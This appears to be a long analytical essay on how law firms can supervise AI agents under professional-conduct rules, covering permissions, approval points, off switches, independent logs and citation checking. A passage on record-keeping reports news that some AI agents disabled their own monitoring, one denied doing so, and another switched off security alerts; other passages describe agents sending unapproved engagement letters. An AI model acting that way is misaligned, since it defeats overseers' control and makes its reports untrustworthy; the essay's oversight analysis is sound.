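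Florida's proposal would have lawyers tell clients when an AI agent is recording their conversations. But if an agent that manages a calendar, the Florida Bar's example, decides on its own to record a meeting, the lawyer may not know in time to ask anyone's permission. The firm should therefore keep recording off unless a person starts it for that meeting.

Syracuse and colleagues offer a clause for engagement letters under which neither the firm nor the client may use AI to record, transcribe or summarise their conversations without prior consent, or rely on a transcript until both have reviewed it. Unlike a general consent to AI, this clause can work as standard wording because it takes no protection away from the client. It also protects the lawyer if the client acts on a mistaken summary of the lawyer's advice.

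### What a lawyer can verify

The duty of confidentiality gives lawyers a more definite list of things to do than the duty of competence does. It can also prevent harm, since it applies before any information has leaked. But most of what lawyers need to know to carry out the list comes from the supplier. California's committee says that reasonable efforts "require more than reliance on generalized marketing assurances" and suggests reading the terms, the privacy policy and the technical documents. These are more precise than an advertisement, and the terms may be enforceable, but the supplier wrote them all, and a partner in a twelve-lawyer firm has no way to confirm, for example, that the supplier deleted a lease from its servers.

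An honest supplier can also break its promises. The Tech-Savvy Lawyer, a blog, describes a fault in March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stood for several months. A lawyer who had read the privacy policy carefully might not have foreseen either event.

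*When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's critique of the New York City Bar's 2024 opinion, calls for a stricter rule. Firms would have to check that suppliers hold recognised security certificates, and could use only AI systems whose suppliers guarantee confidentiality and privilege by contract. The certificates would help, because an outside auditor has examined at least some of the supplier's controls. The guarantee would help less, because courts decide what is privileged and no supplier can promise it. If a supplier breaks its promise of confidentiality, the firm has a claim for money, but this does not make the information secret again.

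Thousands of small firms also waste effort if each reads the same contracts and asks the same few suppliers the same questions. A state bar could hire experts to examine the main products once and publish their findings, including which other companies receive the data. Lawyers would still have to decide whether a product suited a particular client, but they would have better evidence than they can gather alone.

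The firm can test its settings itself. It could put a file about an invented client behind the ethical wall, then ask the agent about that client from an account that should not have access. It could also write to the intake address as a stranger and ask the same question. If the agent reveals anything from the file, the firm has found the fault before a real client's information is at stake.

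## Limiting what the agent can do without approval

Tests of this kind show how an agent behaved during the test, but they don't prevent it from behaving differently later. This matters less for a draft brief, which a lawyer can correct before anyone relies on it, than for an email, which has already reached someone by the time a lawyer finds it in the sent folder.

Meyers and Adler write that for two years lawyers have concentrated on asking an AI system a question and checking its answer. They argue that an agent requires a lawyer to supervise "a system of delegated decisions".

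An example from the Oregon State Bar shows how checking a document differs from deciding whether to send it. A system is told to win a client and sends an engagement letter on its own. The letter may have the right name, the right fee and the firm's usual terms, so a lawyer who proofread it would find nothing to correct, but sending it was still a mistake because nobody at the firm had decided to take the case.

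If the recipient reasonably believes they now have a lawyer, the firm owes them competence, diligence and communication, possibly before anyone there knows who they are. Suppose the letter goes out late on Wednesday night to a woman with a filing deadline on Friday, and she stops looking for a lawyer. If the firm finds the letter on Thursday morning, telling her that the software made a mistake is not enough. Rule 1.16 requires a lawyer who ends a representation to take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving her time to hire someone else, and she has only one day left. If she is also a tenant suing over the sale of the buildings, the firm may have clients on both sides and may have to give up both.

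Oregon's committee recommends clear disclaimers on a firm's website and in its chatbot. These would help when a chatbot merely sounds like a lawyer, but would do little once someone has received an engagement letter, which a sensible person would believe over a notice on a website.

### Setting the scope and the permissions

Much of the trouble in Oregon's example comes from the agent's goal, which defines success as gaining a client but doesn't limit how the agent does it. The twelve-lawyer firm could restrict its intake agent to collecting the person's name, the opponent's name and any deadlines, then passing them to a lawyer.

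National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, compares an agent to a building foreman. The foreman has orders to pour a foundation by Friday, learns that the concrete truck can't come until Monday, and hires another crew for 50% more without asking. The order was clear but set no budget. A firm should therefore tell the agent what it must not do to reach its goal, such as promise a result or contact anyone other than the person who wrote in.

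The agent can still misapply these instructions, so permissions are more dependable. An agent whose account cannot send email cannot send an engagement letter, no matter how it interprets its goal. Security specialists call this the principle of least privilege, meaning that each account gets only the access its job requires. The firm has to apply this principle both to what the agent can do and to which confidential files it can read.

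The same principle determines where to put an approval point. The firm would do better to have the agent save its replies as drafts, and set up the email system so that only a person's account can send them, than to tell the agent to ask before it sends anything. With only that instruction, the control depends on the agent asking.

A firm can easily give an agent more permissions than it intended. Calendar programs usually email an invitation to everyone invited, so an agent that can book appointments may be able to write to strangers even if it has no access to the firm's email. Oregon's example also involves a system that creates further agents without anyone's approval. The firm should put the limits on the account that all the agents share, so that a new agent never has wider permissions than the one that created it.

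The New York State Bar Association's guideline on agents, 9E, refers in its title to systems "Authorized to Act". The phrase is a useful reminder that an agent has only the powers someone at the firm has given it, though that person may have given them by accepting the supplier's default settings.

### Sorting actions by whether the firm can undo them

The State Bar of California's principle that more autonomy calls for more oversight supports stricter controls on the intake agent than on the one that drafts briefs, but it doesn't identify which of the intake agent's actions need approval. Two of Morris's suggested factors are more useful for deciding that: whether the firm can reverse the action and whether the result goes outside the firm.

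Filevine's article sorts tasks into three colours. An agent may do green tasks alone, such as scheduling and routing new enquiries. It may draft yellow tasks, such as research memos, for a lawyer to check. It may not act alone on red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations. The article also recommends that no agent email a client, an opposing lawyer or a court until a person clicks to release the message.

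The release click is a good rule, but the article's list of recipients leaves out people who are not yet clients, and one of those received the letter in Oregon's example. The colours are also too broad. The article makes routing green because it involves no legal judgment, yet an agent that files an email about a Friday deadline under "general enquiries" could cost the sender her case. It is safer to sort individual actions, as in this possible scheme for the intake agent:

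| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Search the client list for a name | There is nothing to undo | The agent acts alone |
| Create a record or a calendar reminder | Yes, if someone notices an error in time | The agent acts alone and a person checks a sample |
| Delete an email or overwrite a record | Perhaps not | The agent has no permission to do it |
| Reply to a stranger | No, though the firm can send a correction | A person approves each reply |
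| Send an engagement letter | No, and the firm may already have a client | A lawyer decides to take the case, then approves the letter |

A rule that required approval only for messages sent outside the firm would not cover deleting an email. Whether the firm can undo an action also depends on how soon it acts. It can correct a wrong calendar date on Monday, but by Saturday the deadline may have passed. Some actions do not belong in the table because they may be prohibited even with approval. Robert reports that Florida's proposed opinion would forbid agents to negotiate claims, regardless of any approval steps a firm added.

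### Approving 300 actions or 30

Suppose the firm receives twenty enquiries a day and the agent takes fifteen actions on each, such as opening the message, copying out the names, searching for conflicts of interest and creating a record. Suppose also that 30 of these 300 daily actions send something outside the firm or bind it, and that most of the 30 are replies and appointments.

Approving all 300 at one minute each would take a person five hours. Approving only the 30, at two minutes each, would take one hour. A paralegal handling the enquiries without an agent, at twenty minutes each, would need six hours and forty minutes. Approving everything therefore saves the firm one hour and forty minutes a day, while approving only the 30 saves five hours and forty minutes.

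Someone who has to approve every action may also miss mistakes. Most of the 300 actions are harmless, and a person who has approved two hundred of them will probably not read the next one carefully. A wrong step can look right by itself. If the agent searches the client list for a woman's name and finds nothing, the approver will agree that there is no conflict, even though she may be listed under her company's name. The agent would also have to stop fifteen times for each enquiry, so an urgent email that arrived in the evening might wait until morning before the agent searched for conflicts.

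A lawyer who approves only some of the agent's actions can miss errors in the earlier steps that shaped them. The agent might copy a deadline as the 18th when the email said the 8th, then draft a reply that repeats the wrong date. The lawyer can catch this only by comparing the reply with the original email, so the software should show both on the same screen.

Approving the 30 also doesn't reveal what the agent failed to do. If it mistakes a desperate message for advertising, it drafts no reply, and the approver has nothing to review. The firm could address this by having the email system list unanswered messages every evening.

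A person could also check a random 30 of the other 270 actions, which would take another half hour at a minute each. This is worth doing to find recurring faults. If the agent makes the same kind of error once a day, the chance of missing every instance over twenty working days is (8/9)²⁰, or about 9%. The check would do little to protect any particular stranger, because a single error has only a one in nine chance of being in the sample.

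Even with the sample, the firm would spend about an hour and a half a day on supervision, and each outgoing message would get more attention than if someone had to approve all 300 actions. The numbers are invented, and a firm whose agent sent most of its work outside the firm would save much less time. But a firm that can identify the actions that matter should spend its supervision time on those.

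### Who gets the alert, and who can stop the agent

Oregon's committee considers it prudent for a chatbot system to notify a responsible lawyer automatically when it talks to a potential client. The lawyer can promptly review the conversation to see whether it has created a lawyer-client relationship or triggered other duties. If necessary, the lawyer can then either proceed with the case or tell the person that no relationship will follow.

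This review happens after the conversation, whereas the committee wants a lawyer to approve an agent's autonomous actions beforehand. The difference makes sense because a client can wait until the next morning for an engagement letter, but a person using a chat window won't wait for a lawyer to approve every sentence.

*California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (Stephens, 2026) asks who the supervising lawyer is when a system works through the night. The conduct rules don't settle this, so the firm has to decide. It should name one lawyer, and a deputy for when that lawyer is in court, because if alerts go to a shared mailbox, each lawyer may assume that someone else has dealt with them.

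The firm must also decide what happens if nobody responds. If the agent sends its draft after waiting an hour, the draft can go out without anyone's approval, so the default should be to hold it. Holding a draft can also do harm, for example if the person waiting for the reply has two days left to file a claim. The system should send any email that mentions a deadline to the deputy as well, perhaps with a phone alert.

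Oregon's committee expects lawyers to understand how they can monitor and modify a chatbot's responses, but neither it nor California's committee mentions an off switch. A lawyer who finds that an agent is sending wrong answers to strangers will want to stop it before rewriting its instructions. Disabling the agent's accounts is more dependable than typing "stop," which works only if the agent reads the message and obeys it.

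Both the receptionist and the partners should be able to stop the agent. A needless stop might slow the firm's work for an afternoon, while a faulty agent could write to every enquirer in the inbox during a partner's lunch. After a stop, someone has to take over the unfinished work, including emails that the agent opened but never answered. If the firm has never practised this, it may find that nobody knows which emails those are.

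### Keeping records that the agent does not write

Morris thinks a firm should be able to audit the consequential uses of its AI but does not need to keep every prompt. For high-stakes work, Filevine's article recommends saving the agent's "reasoning log", a step-by-step account of what it did and why, in the client's permanent file.

Such an account can help a lawyer find where a task went wrong, but it can include the agent's own explanations, which may be wrong or incomplete. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), AI companies disclosed in October 2026 that some of their agents had worked around restrictions, and one OpenAI agent that had weakened its own monitoring denied doing so. A supervisor who relied on that agent's account would have believed the monitoring still worked.

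The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that another of OpenAI's agents, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. Both agents were doing internal coding jobs, so the incidents don't show how often an agent in a law firm would behave like this. They are still a good reason to send the responsible lawyer's alerts from a system the agent cannot change.

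A supervisor needs records that the agent does not write. Many of the firm's systems already keep such records, or a technician can set them to do so. An email server can record every message sent, a document system can record every file opened, and a calendar can keep a history of changes. The agent should not have permission to edit these records or change what they cover. The firm should also keep a list of who approved which text and when.

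The firm can then compare the list of approvals with the email server's record of sent messages. If there are 30 approvals and 31 messages, somebody should stop the agent and read the extra message. A program can run this comparison every few minutes, which matters because checking the log only after a client complains is too late to prevent the damage. The records will contain client information, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as the client files.

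### Does a duty to approve everything defeat the purpose?

California's guidance makes lawyers responsible for approving all of a system's outputs and decisions. An agent decides something at almost every step, so a strict reader could say that approving 30 actions out of 300 is not enough.

The first draft of California's new comment to Rule 1.1 would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. Stephens argues that a duty like this cancels the benefit of having an agent. If "output" means only the final product, the lawyer may miss errors in the steps that led to it, but if it means every step, the lawyer has to redo the work by hand. Stephens expects that firms with offices in several states would apply California's standard everywhere to avoid maintaining a separate set-up for one state,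 or that lawyers would ignore the rule.

Stephens is a director at Steno, which sells technology and services to lawyers and so could gain from a looser rule. The column also appeared on 2 July, about three weeks after the bar's ethics committee had replaced the sentence it criticizes, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new standard is professional judgment over "all aspects" of the use of AI. This is an improvement because a lawyer can exercise judgment about a step by deciding in advance that the agent may take it alone, but cannot verify a result that doesn't exist yet. However, "all aspects" is broad enough that the same objection could still be raised.

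One reply is that lawyers can control an agent through its design, using their judgment to set its scope and permissions and then approving only the actions that matter. Morris takes roughly this view, rejecting both "verify every word" and "review only the final output" as rules for every case. But whoever sets the limits has to anticipate what could go wrong. A partner who blocks the agent's email may not think to block calendar invitations, so the firm still needs the logs and the random sample.

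The other reply is to give the agent less autonomy. If a firm can't afford to supervise an agent that acts, it can use one that only drafts. The conduct rules don't entitle lawyers to use every method that saves time, and Stephens gives too little weight to the protection gained by giving up some efficiency. This reply seems clearly right for engagement letters, because a lawyer can read one in two minutes and the firm gains almost nothing by letting the agent send it unread. Requiring a lawyer to approve searches of the client list would add delay and very little protection, so it makes more sense to control those searches through the system's design.

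Stephens also raises the possibility of an exception for agents, under which thorough verification of the final output would satisfy the lawyer's duty. This might work for a brief, but it would fail for intake, where the agent sends a series of emails that each take effect immediately and there is no final output to verify.

The text of the rules mostly supports controlling an agent through its design. Rule 5.3 requires supervisors to make reasonable efforts, but they do not have to approve each thing an assistant does. Paralegals update records and book appointments every day without asking for approval. Rule 1.1 likewise requires only as much thoroughness as the work reasonably needs.

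Read as a whole, California's guidance also suggests that lawyers need not approve every action, despite its sentence about approving all outputs. The committee says lawyers' duty of oversight grows with the system's autonomy, which it could hardly do if they already had to approve everything. The committee also singles out certain actions for human review, such as court filings and sending client information outside the firm. That would be unnecessary if every action needed approval. Oregon's committee wants lawyers to review all communications from chatbots that talk to the public, but allows them to do so afterwards.

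The guidance is also only advisory. The proposed amendments would add comments to the rules, and under California's Rule 1.0 a comment helps interpret a rule but is not itself a basis for discipline. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) suggests that the amendments would make the guidance more than advisory, but a regulator would still have to show that the lawyer broke the rule itself. That would be difficult if the firm had set sensible limits on its agent and the only complaint was that no lawyer had approved one search of the client list.

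A charge of failing to supervise would be easier to prove against a firm that had connected the agent to its email and accepted the default settings. Whether a lawyer's efforts were reasonable depends partly on how much trouble a precaution would have been, and withholding an agent's permission to send email usually takes a few minutes. A firm whose agent sent an engagement letter that no lawyer had seen would have trouble explaining why it hadn't withheld that permission.

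## Checking the work before it is used

A firm that controls what its agent can send can stop it from sending an engagement letter without approval, but those controls won't catch errors in a brief that a lawyer chooses to file. Catching them depends on the lawyer's review before signing.

Under ABA Opinion 512, how thoroughly a lawyer must check that AI output is accurate and sufficient depends on the tool and the task. The opinion warns that relying on the output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate Rule 1.1, the duty of competence, in a passage reproduced in Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*. It is stricter about AI-assisted work for a court. Before submitting such work, the lawyer must check for and correct false citations, misstatements of law, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments.

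The State Bar of California goes further than the ABA, telling lawyers to verify AI-assisted work independently before relying on it "in any context". Taken literally, this covers even a list of possible arguments that a lawyer asks for on the first day of a case, although the ABA would accept a lighter check of such a list.

### What a signature certifies

Lawyers had to vouch for their filings long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Minnesota attorney general's office filed an expert's declaration without noticing that it contained fake citations. According to *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, the federal court called a lawyer's duty under Rule 11 a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

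New York's rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) lets lawyers use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. A stricter model rule, which each court may adopt, requires anyone who used AI on a paper to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the paper then certifies that the review took place and that the paper contains no such fabrication. The rule excludes material offered as evidence, so it might not cover an expert's declaration like the one in Minnesota.

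According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change the More They Stay the Same*, the committee that proposed the rule said it created no new duty, because lawyers already had to review their papers for accuracy. Under older New York rules, signing a paper also certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous argument.

Florida's rule took effect two weeks after New York's. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI and covers people who represent themselves. The court also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, because it wanted to replace varying local orders.

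Under another clause of the Florida rule, the signer represents that there are good grounds for the document, but only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such limit, so a lawyer who checked every citation carefully and still missed an invented case has made a false representation, although the court may decide not to impose a sanction. This is stricter than Rule 5.3, which requires only reasonable efforts.

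Both states' rules are aimed mainly at invented authorities. A Florida court could read "accurately cited" to require that a case support the lawyer's point, or to require only that its name, volume and page be correct. Neither certification covers a case the brief leaves out. Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse controlling authority if the other side hasn't, but only if they know of it. A lawyer who relied on an agent's research may not know that such authority exists.

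### From invented cases to bad strategy

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the false citations found in real court filings into five kinds. They planted errors of each kind in excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, added AI-generated descriptions of cases, and tested whether AI systems could find the errors. GPT-5, an August 2025 model, found the most errors, 84.4% of them, with legal and web search tools. The last two rows of this table list errors that the test did not include.

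| Error in the brief | How a lawyer can find it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | More than 80% |
| The citation belongs to another case | Look it up and compare the names | More than 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Open the page | 52.8% |
| The quotation differs from the original | Search the opinion for the words | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | Read the relevant part of the opinion | 83.2% |
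| A controlling case is missing | Research the question again | Not tested |
| The brief makes the wrong argument | Think through the case again | Not tested |

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers partly because many appear only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which it could not use. The score for misdescribed cases may overstate its ability. In the data, 258 of the 300 AI-generated descriptions were wrong, so a system that tended to mark every description as wrong would have done well on them.

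Missing cases are harder to find, like omissions from the lease summaries. Williams cites a New York judge who considers "jurisdictional slippage" a major problem in AI-generated filings, such as when a filing ignores controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts. A lawyer can look for these gaps by researching the other side's argument and checking whether the brief answers the best cases against the client. This takes less time than repeating all the agent's research, but the lawyer will still miss any case that their own search doesn't find.

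A bad choice of strategy is even harder to spot in a finished draft. Suppose the firm's second client is a supplier whose customer has sued over a late delivery. The agent finds two possible defences, that the contract excused the delay and that the customer sued too late. It finds more cases about the first, so it drops the second. The lawyer receives 20 pages on excused delay, supported by 40 genuine cases, with no mention of the defence that might have ended the lawsuit.

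No citation check would reveal this. The lawyer could catch it by reading the customer's complaint and listing the defences before opening the draft. Better still, the firm could add an approval point after the research, where the agent presents the possible arguments and waits for the lawyer to choose. That might take ten minutes, and the lawyer would not have to throw away a finished brief.

### Four hours for 40 citations

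A lawyer needs about a minute to confirm that a cited case exists, or 40 minutes for a brief that cites 40 cases. Opening each case, reading the relevant passage and comparing it with the brief takes about six minutes per case, or four hours in total. The quick check would catch an invented case but miss a real one that held the opposite of what the brief claims.

Even the full check will miss some errors. Suppose two of the citations are bad and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each. The chance of catching both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so at least one will reach the judge 19% of the time. If an equally good second reviewer checks the citations independently, each bad one has a 1% chance of getting past both reviewers. The chance that at least one reaches the judge then falls to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

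Real reviewers are not independent, mainly because they tend to find the same errors difficult. Suppose any reviewer would catch four out of five bad citations, but the fifth is subtle and each reviewer catches it only half the time. Each reviewer still catches 90% overall, but two reviewers will both miss a subtle error a quarter of the time, so 5% of all bad citations survive both reviews. If a filing contains two bad citations, the chance that at least one reaches the judge is then almost 10%, about five times the figure for independent reviewers.

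The second reviewer may also read less carefully, knowing that a colleague has already checked the brief. The firm would get more from the second reviewer's four hours by assigning a different task. One lawyer could check the citations while the other, without reading the first lawyer's notes, looked for cases the brief should have cited.

An AI checker could serve as an additional reviewer, but the systems that Liu and colleagues tested were poor substitutes for a lawyer. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the data were bad. An ordinary brief should have a much smaller share of bad citations, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

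Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the systems searched. It lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, flagged 65.9% of them as errors. GPT-5 searched elsewhere more often and flagged 25%. Firms can now buy newer models, and a checker connected to a full legal database would probably do better. The tested systems still helped find extra mistakes, including more than ten citation errors by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. Spending six minutes on a false alarm is acceptable, but a lawyer should still check citations that the software does not flag.

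### How well people catch AI errors

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that the proofreading skills lawyers develop over their careers are badly suited to AI errors. That is plausible, because an invented case has a normal name and citation and so doesn't look wrong on the page the way a typing mistake does. Williams found no studies measuring how often lawyers catch AI errors, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on law students and from other professions.

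In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. AI World (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, but o1-preview introduced new ones. The students were supposed to produce good work with these tools, so their own review evidently did not remove every error. The trial is weaker evidence about current products, since o1-preview dates from 2024.

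*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a trial of court review, using Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant never responded. A court can then rule for the creditor, but it should first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers built an AI assistant that assessed each requirement and highlighted the evidence in the original documents. In a study of 66 law students, they compared those who used the assistant with those who did not. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students had to search many documents, with up to 62% fewer errors.

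These averages do not show how often the students accepted a wrong recommendation. The task was also closer to the lease review than to the brief, because the students had all the relevant documents and a fixed list of requirements, while there is no complete list of what a brief should contain.

Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and others (2024), in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the students' time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests the firm should have its agent mark the termination clause in each lease as well as summarise it.

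Bad experiences may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. But the students were describing their own habits, and people who check more are also more likely to discover a fabrication. Citing an invented case apparently did not make one Alabama lawyer more careful. Scientific American reports that he promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

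Research on judges has mostly examined bias in their own decisions. Studies collected in *Man and machine* (2026) found that judges are prone to anchoring, in which the first figure or answer a person sees influences their later judgment. This research gives little reason to think that experienced lawyers can read a confidently worded draft without being influenced by it, though it does not measure how well judges detect AI errors.

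Other professions have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, for much longer than the legal profession has. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using automated systems in aviation and monitoring jobs have overlooked problems the system did not flag and acted on its wrong advice. Researchers have also found the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Having to sign a document might therefore lead lawyers to check it more carefully, though no experiment has tested this.

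### Designing a better check

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software security, summarises research on what makes people check a machine's output more carefully. People over-rely on the machine less when they are asked to reach their own answer before seeing its answer. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

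Before opening the agent's draft of the brief, the lawyer could write down the likely arguments and leading cases. The draft should link each claim to the exact passage that supports it, because the lawyer might find an explanation convincing without reading the case.

The lawyer should also check beyond the first few pages, because good citations at the start of a brief prove little about the rest. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a run of correct output makes a later fabrication more dangerous, because the reader has started to trust the tool. Its evidence is a highly simplified mathematical model of how AI produces text, in which the output can switch from sound analysis to fabrication partway through a brief. The model contains no human readers, so the claim about trust is only a reasonable guess.

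### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, disputes the claim that AI will make legal practice much cheaper. Yuvaraj hypothesizes in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater cost of verification, so AI will often have negligible value for lawyers. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on particular parts of a case.

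Suppose a lawyer would need 20 hours to research and write the brief alone. With the agent, the lawyer spends an hour giving instructions, four hours checking citations, five hours looking for missing authority and four hours revising. That takes 14 hours in total and saves six. If the draft is poor and needs ten hours of revision, the total is 20 hours and the lawyer saves no time.

Part of the checking only replaces reading the lawyer would have done anyway. A lawyer who writes a brief by hand reads the cases along the way and needs much less time to check them at the end. The time an AI agent saves therefore depends on how much of the original work the lawyer has to repeat. The saving may be very large for the leases, where the lawyer can check a sample, but Yuvaraj could well be right about a brief on an unsettled question.

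The experiments do not support the paradox as a general rule. The students in Los Angeles cases were faster even though their time included reviewing the assistant's recommendations. But one of the Schwarcz trial's researchers acknowledges in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers. A partner who can write a routine motion from memory has less to gain from AI than a student does.

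Checking may also take longer as the drafts become more ambitious. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write legal documents and found that newer models included more citations per document, and to less familiar cases. At six minutes per citation, checking 60 citations would take six hours, compared with four hours for 40. The lawyer can limit this time by telling the agent to cite only the cases the argument needs.

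A lawyer under pressure can also save time by not checking the work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the time saved. This seems too optimistic, since Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and found the number still growing. Penalties also give lawyers the strongest reason to check for invented cases, which an opponent can quickly expose. A lawyer is much less likely to be penalized for missing a useful case that nobody else finds.

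### When the agent is more accurate than the lawyer

If agents become more accurate than lawyers, a lawyer's review could make the work worse. Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but changes a share *f* of the right answers to wrong ones. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review helps only if *ec*, the errors removed, is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, the errors added.

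A reviewer who catches 80% of an agent's errors but makes 1% of its right answers wrong would cut a 10% error rate to 2.9%, but raise a 1% error rate to about 1.2%. When an agent makes so few errors, even a careful and reasonably skilled reviewer can introduce more errors than they remove.

This argument is weakest for citations. A lawyer who doubts a quotation can open the case and compare the words, so *f* should be close to zero. The lawyer can do this without being better than the agent at finding cases. The danger is greater when the reviewer relies on an impression and, for example, deletes a correct argument because it is unfamiliar. A good rule is to investigate any disagreement with the agent before changing anything.

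Lawyers still have plenty to correct in agents' legal research, since the best agent on the November leaderboard passed little more than half of the questions. But unaided human review also misses defects. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that the Los Angeles court had already decided for the creditor and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether. The court's lawyers have about four minutes on average to check more than a dozen requirements in each case.

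Another reason to have a lawyer review the brief, besides accuracy, is to check that it fits the client's goals. Suppose the agent's strongest argument accuses the customer of fraud, but the supplier hopes to keep doing business with that customer. The supplier might reject that argument even if it is legally correct. Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives of the case and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue them. The lawyer can do this even if the agent is better at research.

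These are good reasons for a lawyer to choose the arguments and talk to the client, but they don't show that the lawyer must personally spend six minutes on every citation. If software became clearly better than lawyers at checking citations, requiring the lawyer to repeat the work would cost the client four hours of fees for very little protection. New York's model rule could then become awkward to apply, because it requires the signer to review the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabrications, but doesn't specify whether a separate program counts as independent. Florida's rule would need no change, since it requires only that the authorities exist and are accurately cited, and lets the lawyer decide how to check.

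## Managing a firm's use of agents

The lawyer who signs a brief must check it, but the firm's partners also have duties, even if they have never used the agent. Rules 5.1(a) and 5.3(a) make them responsible for firm-wide measures, which under ABA Opinion 512 include clear policies on generative AI and training in its use. A partner who leaves AI to younger colleagues may therefore violate these rules even if the agent makes no mistakes.

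After a firm adopts policies, its managers must test whether the policies "are being used and are functional", according to the State Bar of Arizona's *Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests or Are Managers or Supervisors*. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Your ethical duty of supervision* (2019) recommends backing up policies with training and an audit. Having no policy can also be a violation. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Here’s Looking at You, Kid* (2019) describes a lawyer who failed to supervise her staff because the firm had no written policy on cash payments.

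How formal the measures must be depends partly on the firm's size. Under a comment to Rule 5.1 in the Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules*, informal supervision and periodic review are ordinarily enough in "a small firm of experienced lawyers". The twelve-lawyer firm could rely on this comment for its lawyers, but it is a weak reason to have no written policy on the agent. Experienced lawyers who share an office tend to notice when a colleague is in trouble, but no one is there to hear the intake agent's conversations late at night.

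### When a partner gives the order

California's bar expects junior lawyers to judge for themselves whether a supervisor's instructions about an agent are proper. Model Rule 5.2 protects junior lawyers who follow a supervisor's instructions only when the question of professional duty is arguable and the supervisor's answer is reasonable.

An associate may follow a partner's instruction to check 60 of the buyer's leases instead of 300, because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the number. But if the partner says to file the agent's brief without opening any of the cases it cites, both lawyers would be responsible, because reasonable lawyers would agree that this is wrong.

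It is hard for an associate to refuse a partner's order when that partner also decides on the associate's promotion. The North Dakota Courts note that some firms let junior lawyers take ethical problems confidentially to a designated senior partner or a committee. In a firm of twelve, the designated partner may be close to the one who gave the order, so the associate might do better to call the state bar's ethics hotline, if it has one. The firm's policy should give the number.

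### A policy for the twelve-lawyer firm

The Alabama State Bar wants firms to manage AI as carefully as they manage clients' money. Its guidance recommends a written policy that sets out the approved tools, their permitted uses and how people must check the results. It also suggests appointing a coordinator to vet tools, keep records of their use and answer questions from staff.

For agents, Alabama's bar adds regular audits of activity logs and a written list of the tasks an agent may perform by itself. It also tells lawyers to have a documented human checkpoint "before any action is taken". Read literally, that instruction would leave nothing for the agent to do by itself, so the list makes sense only if the checkpoint applies just to actions with serious consequences.

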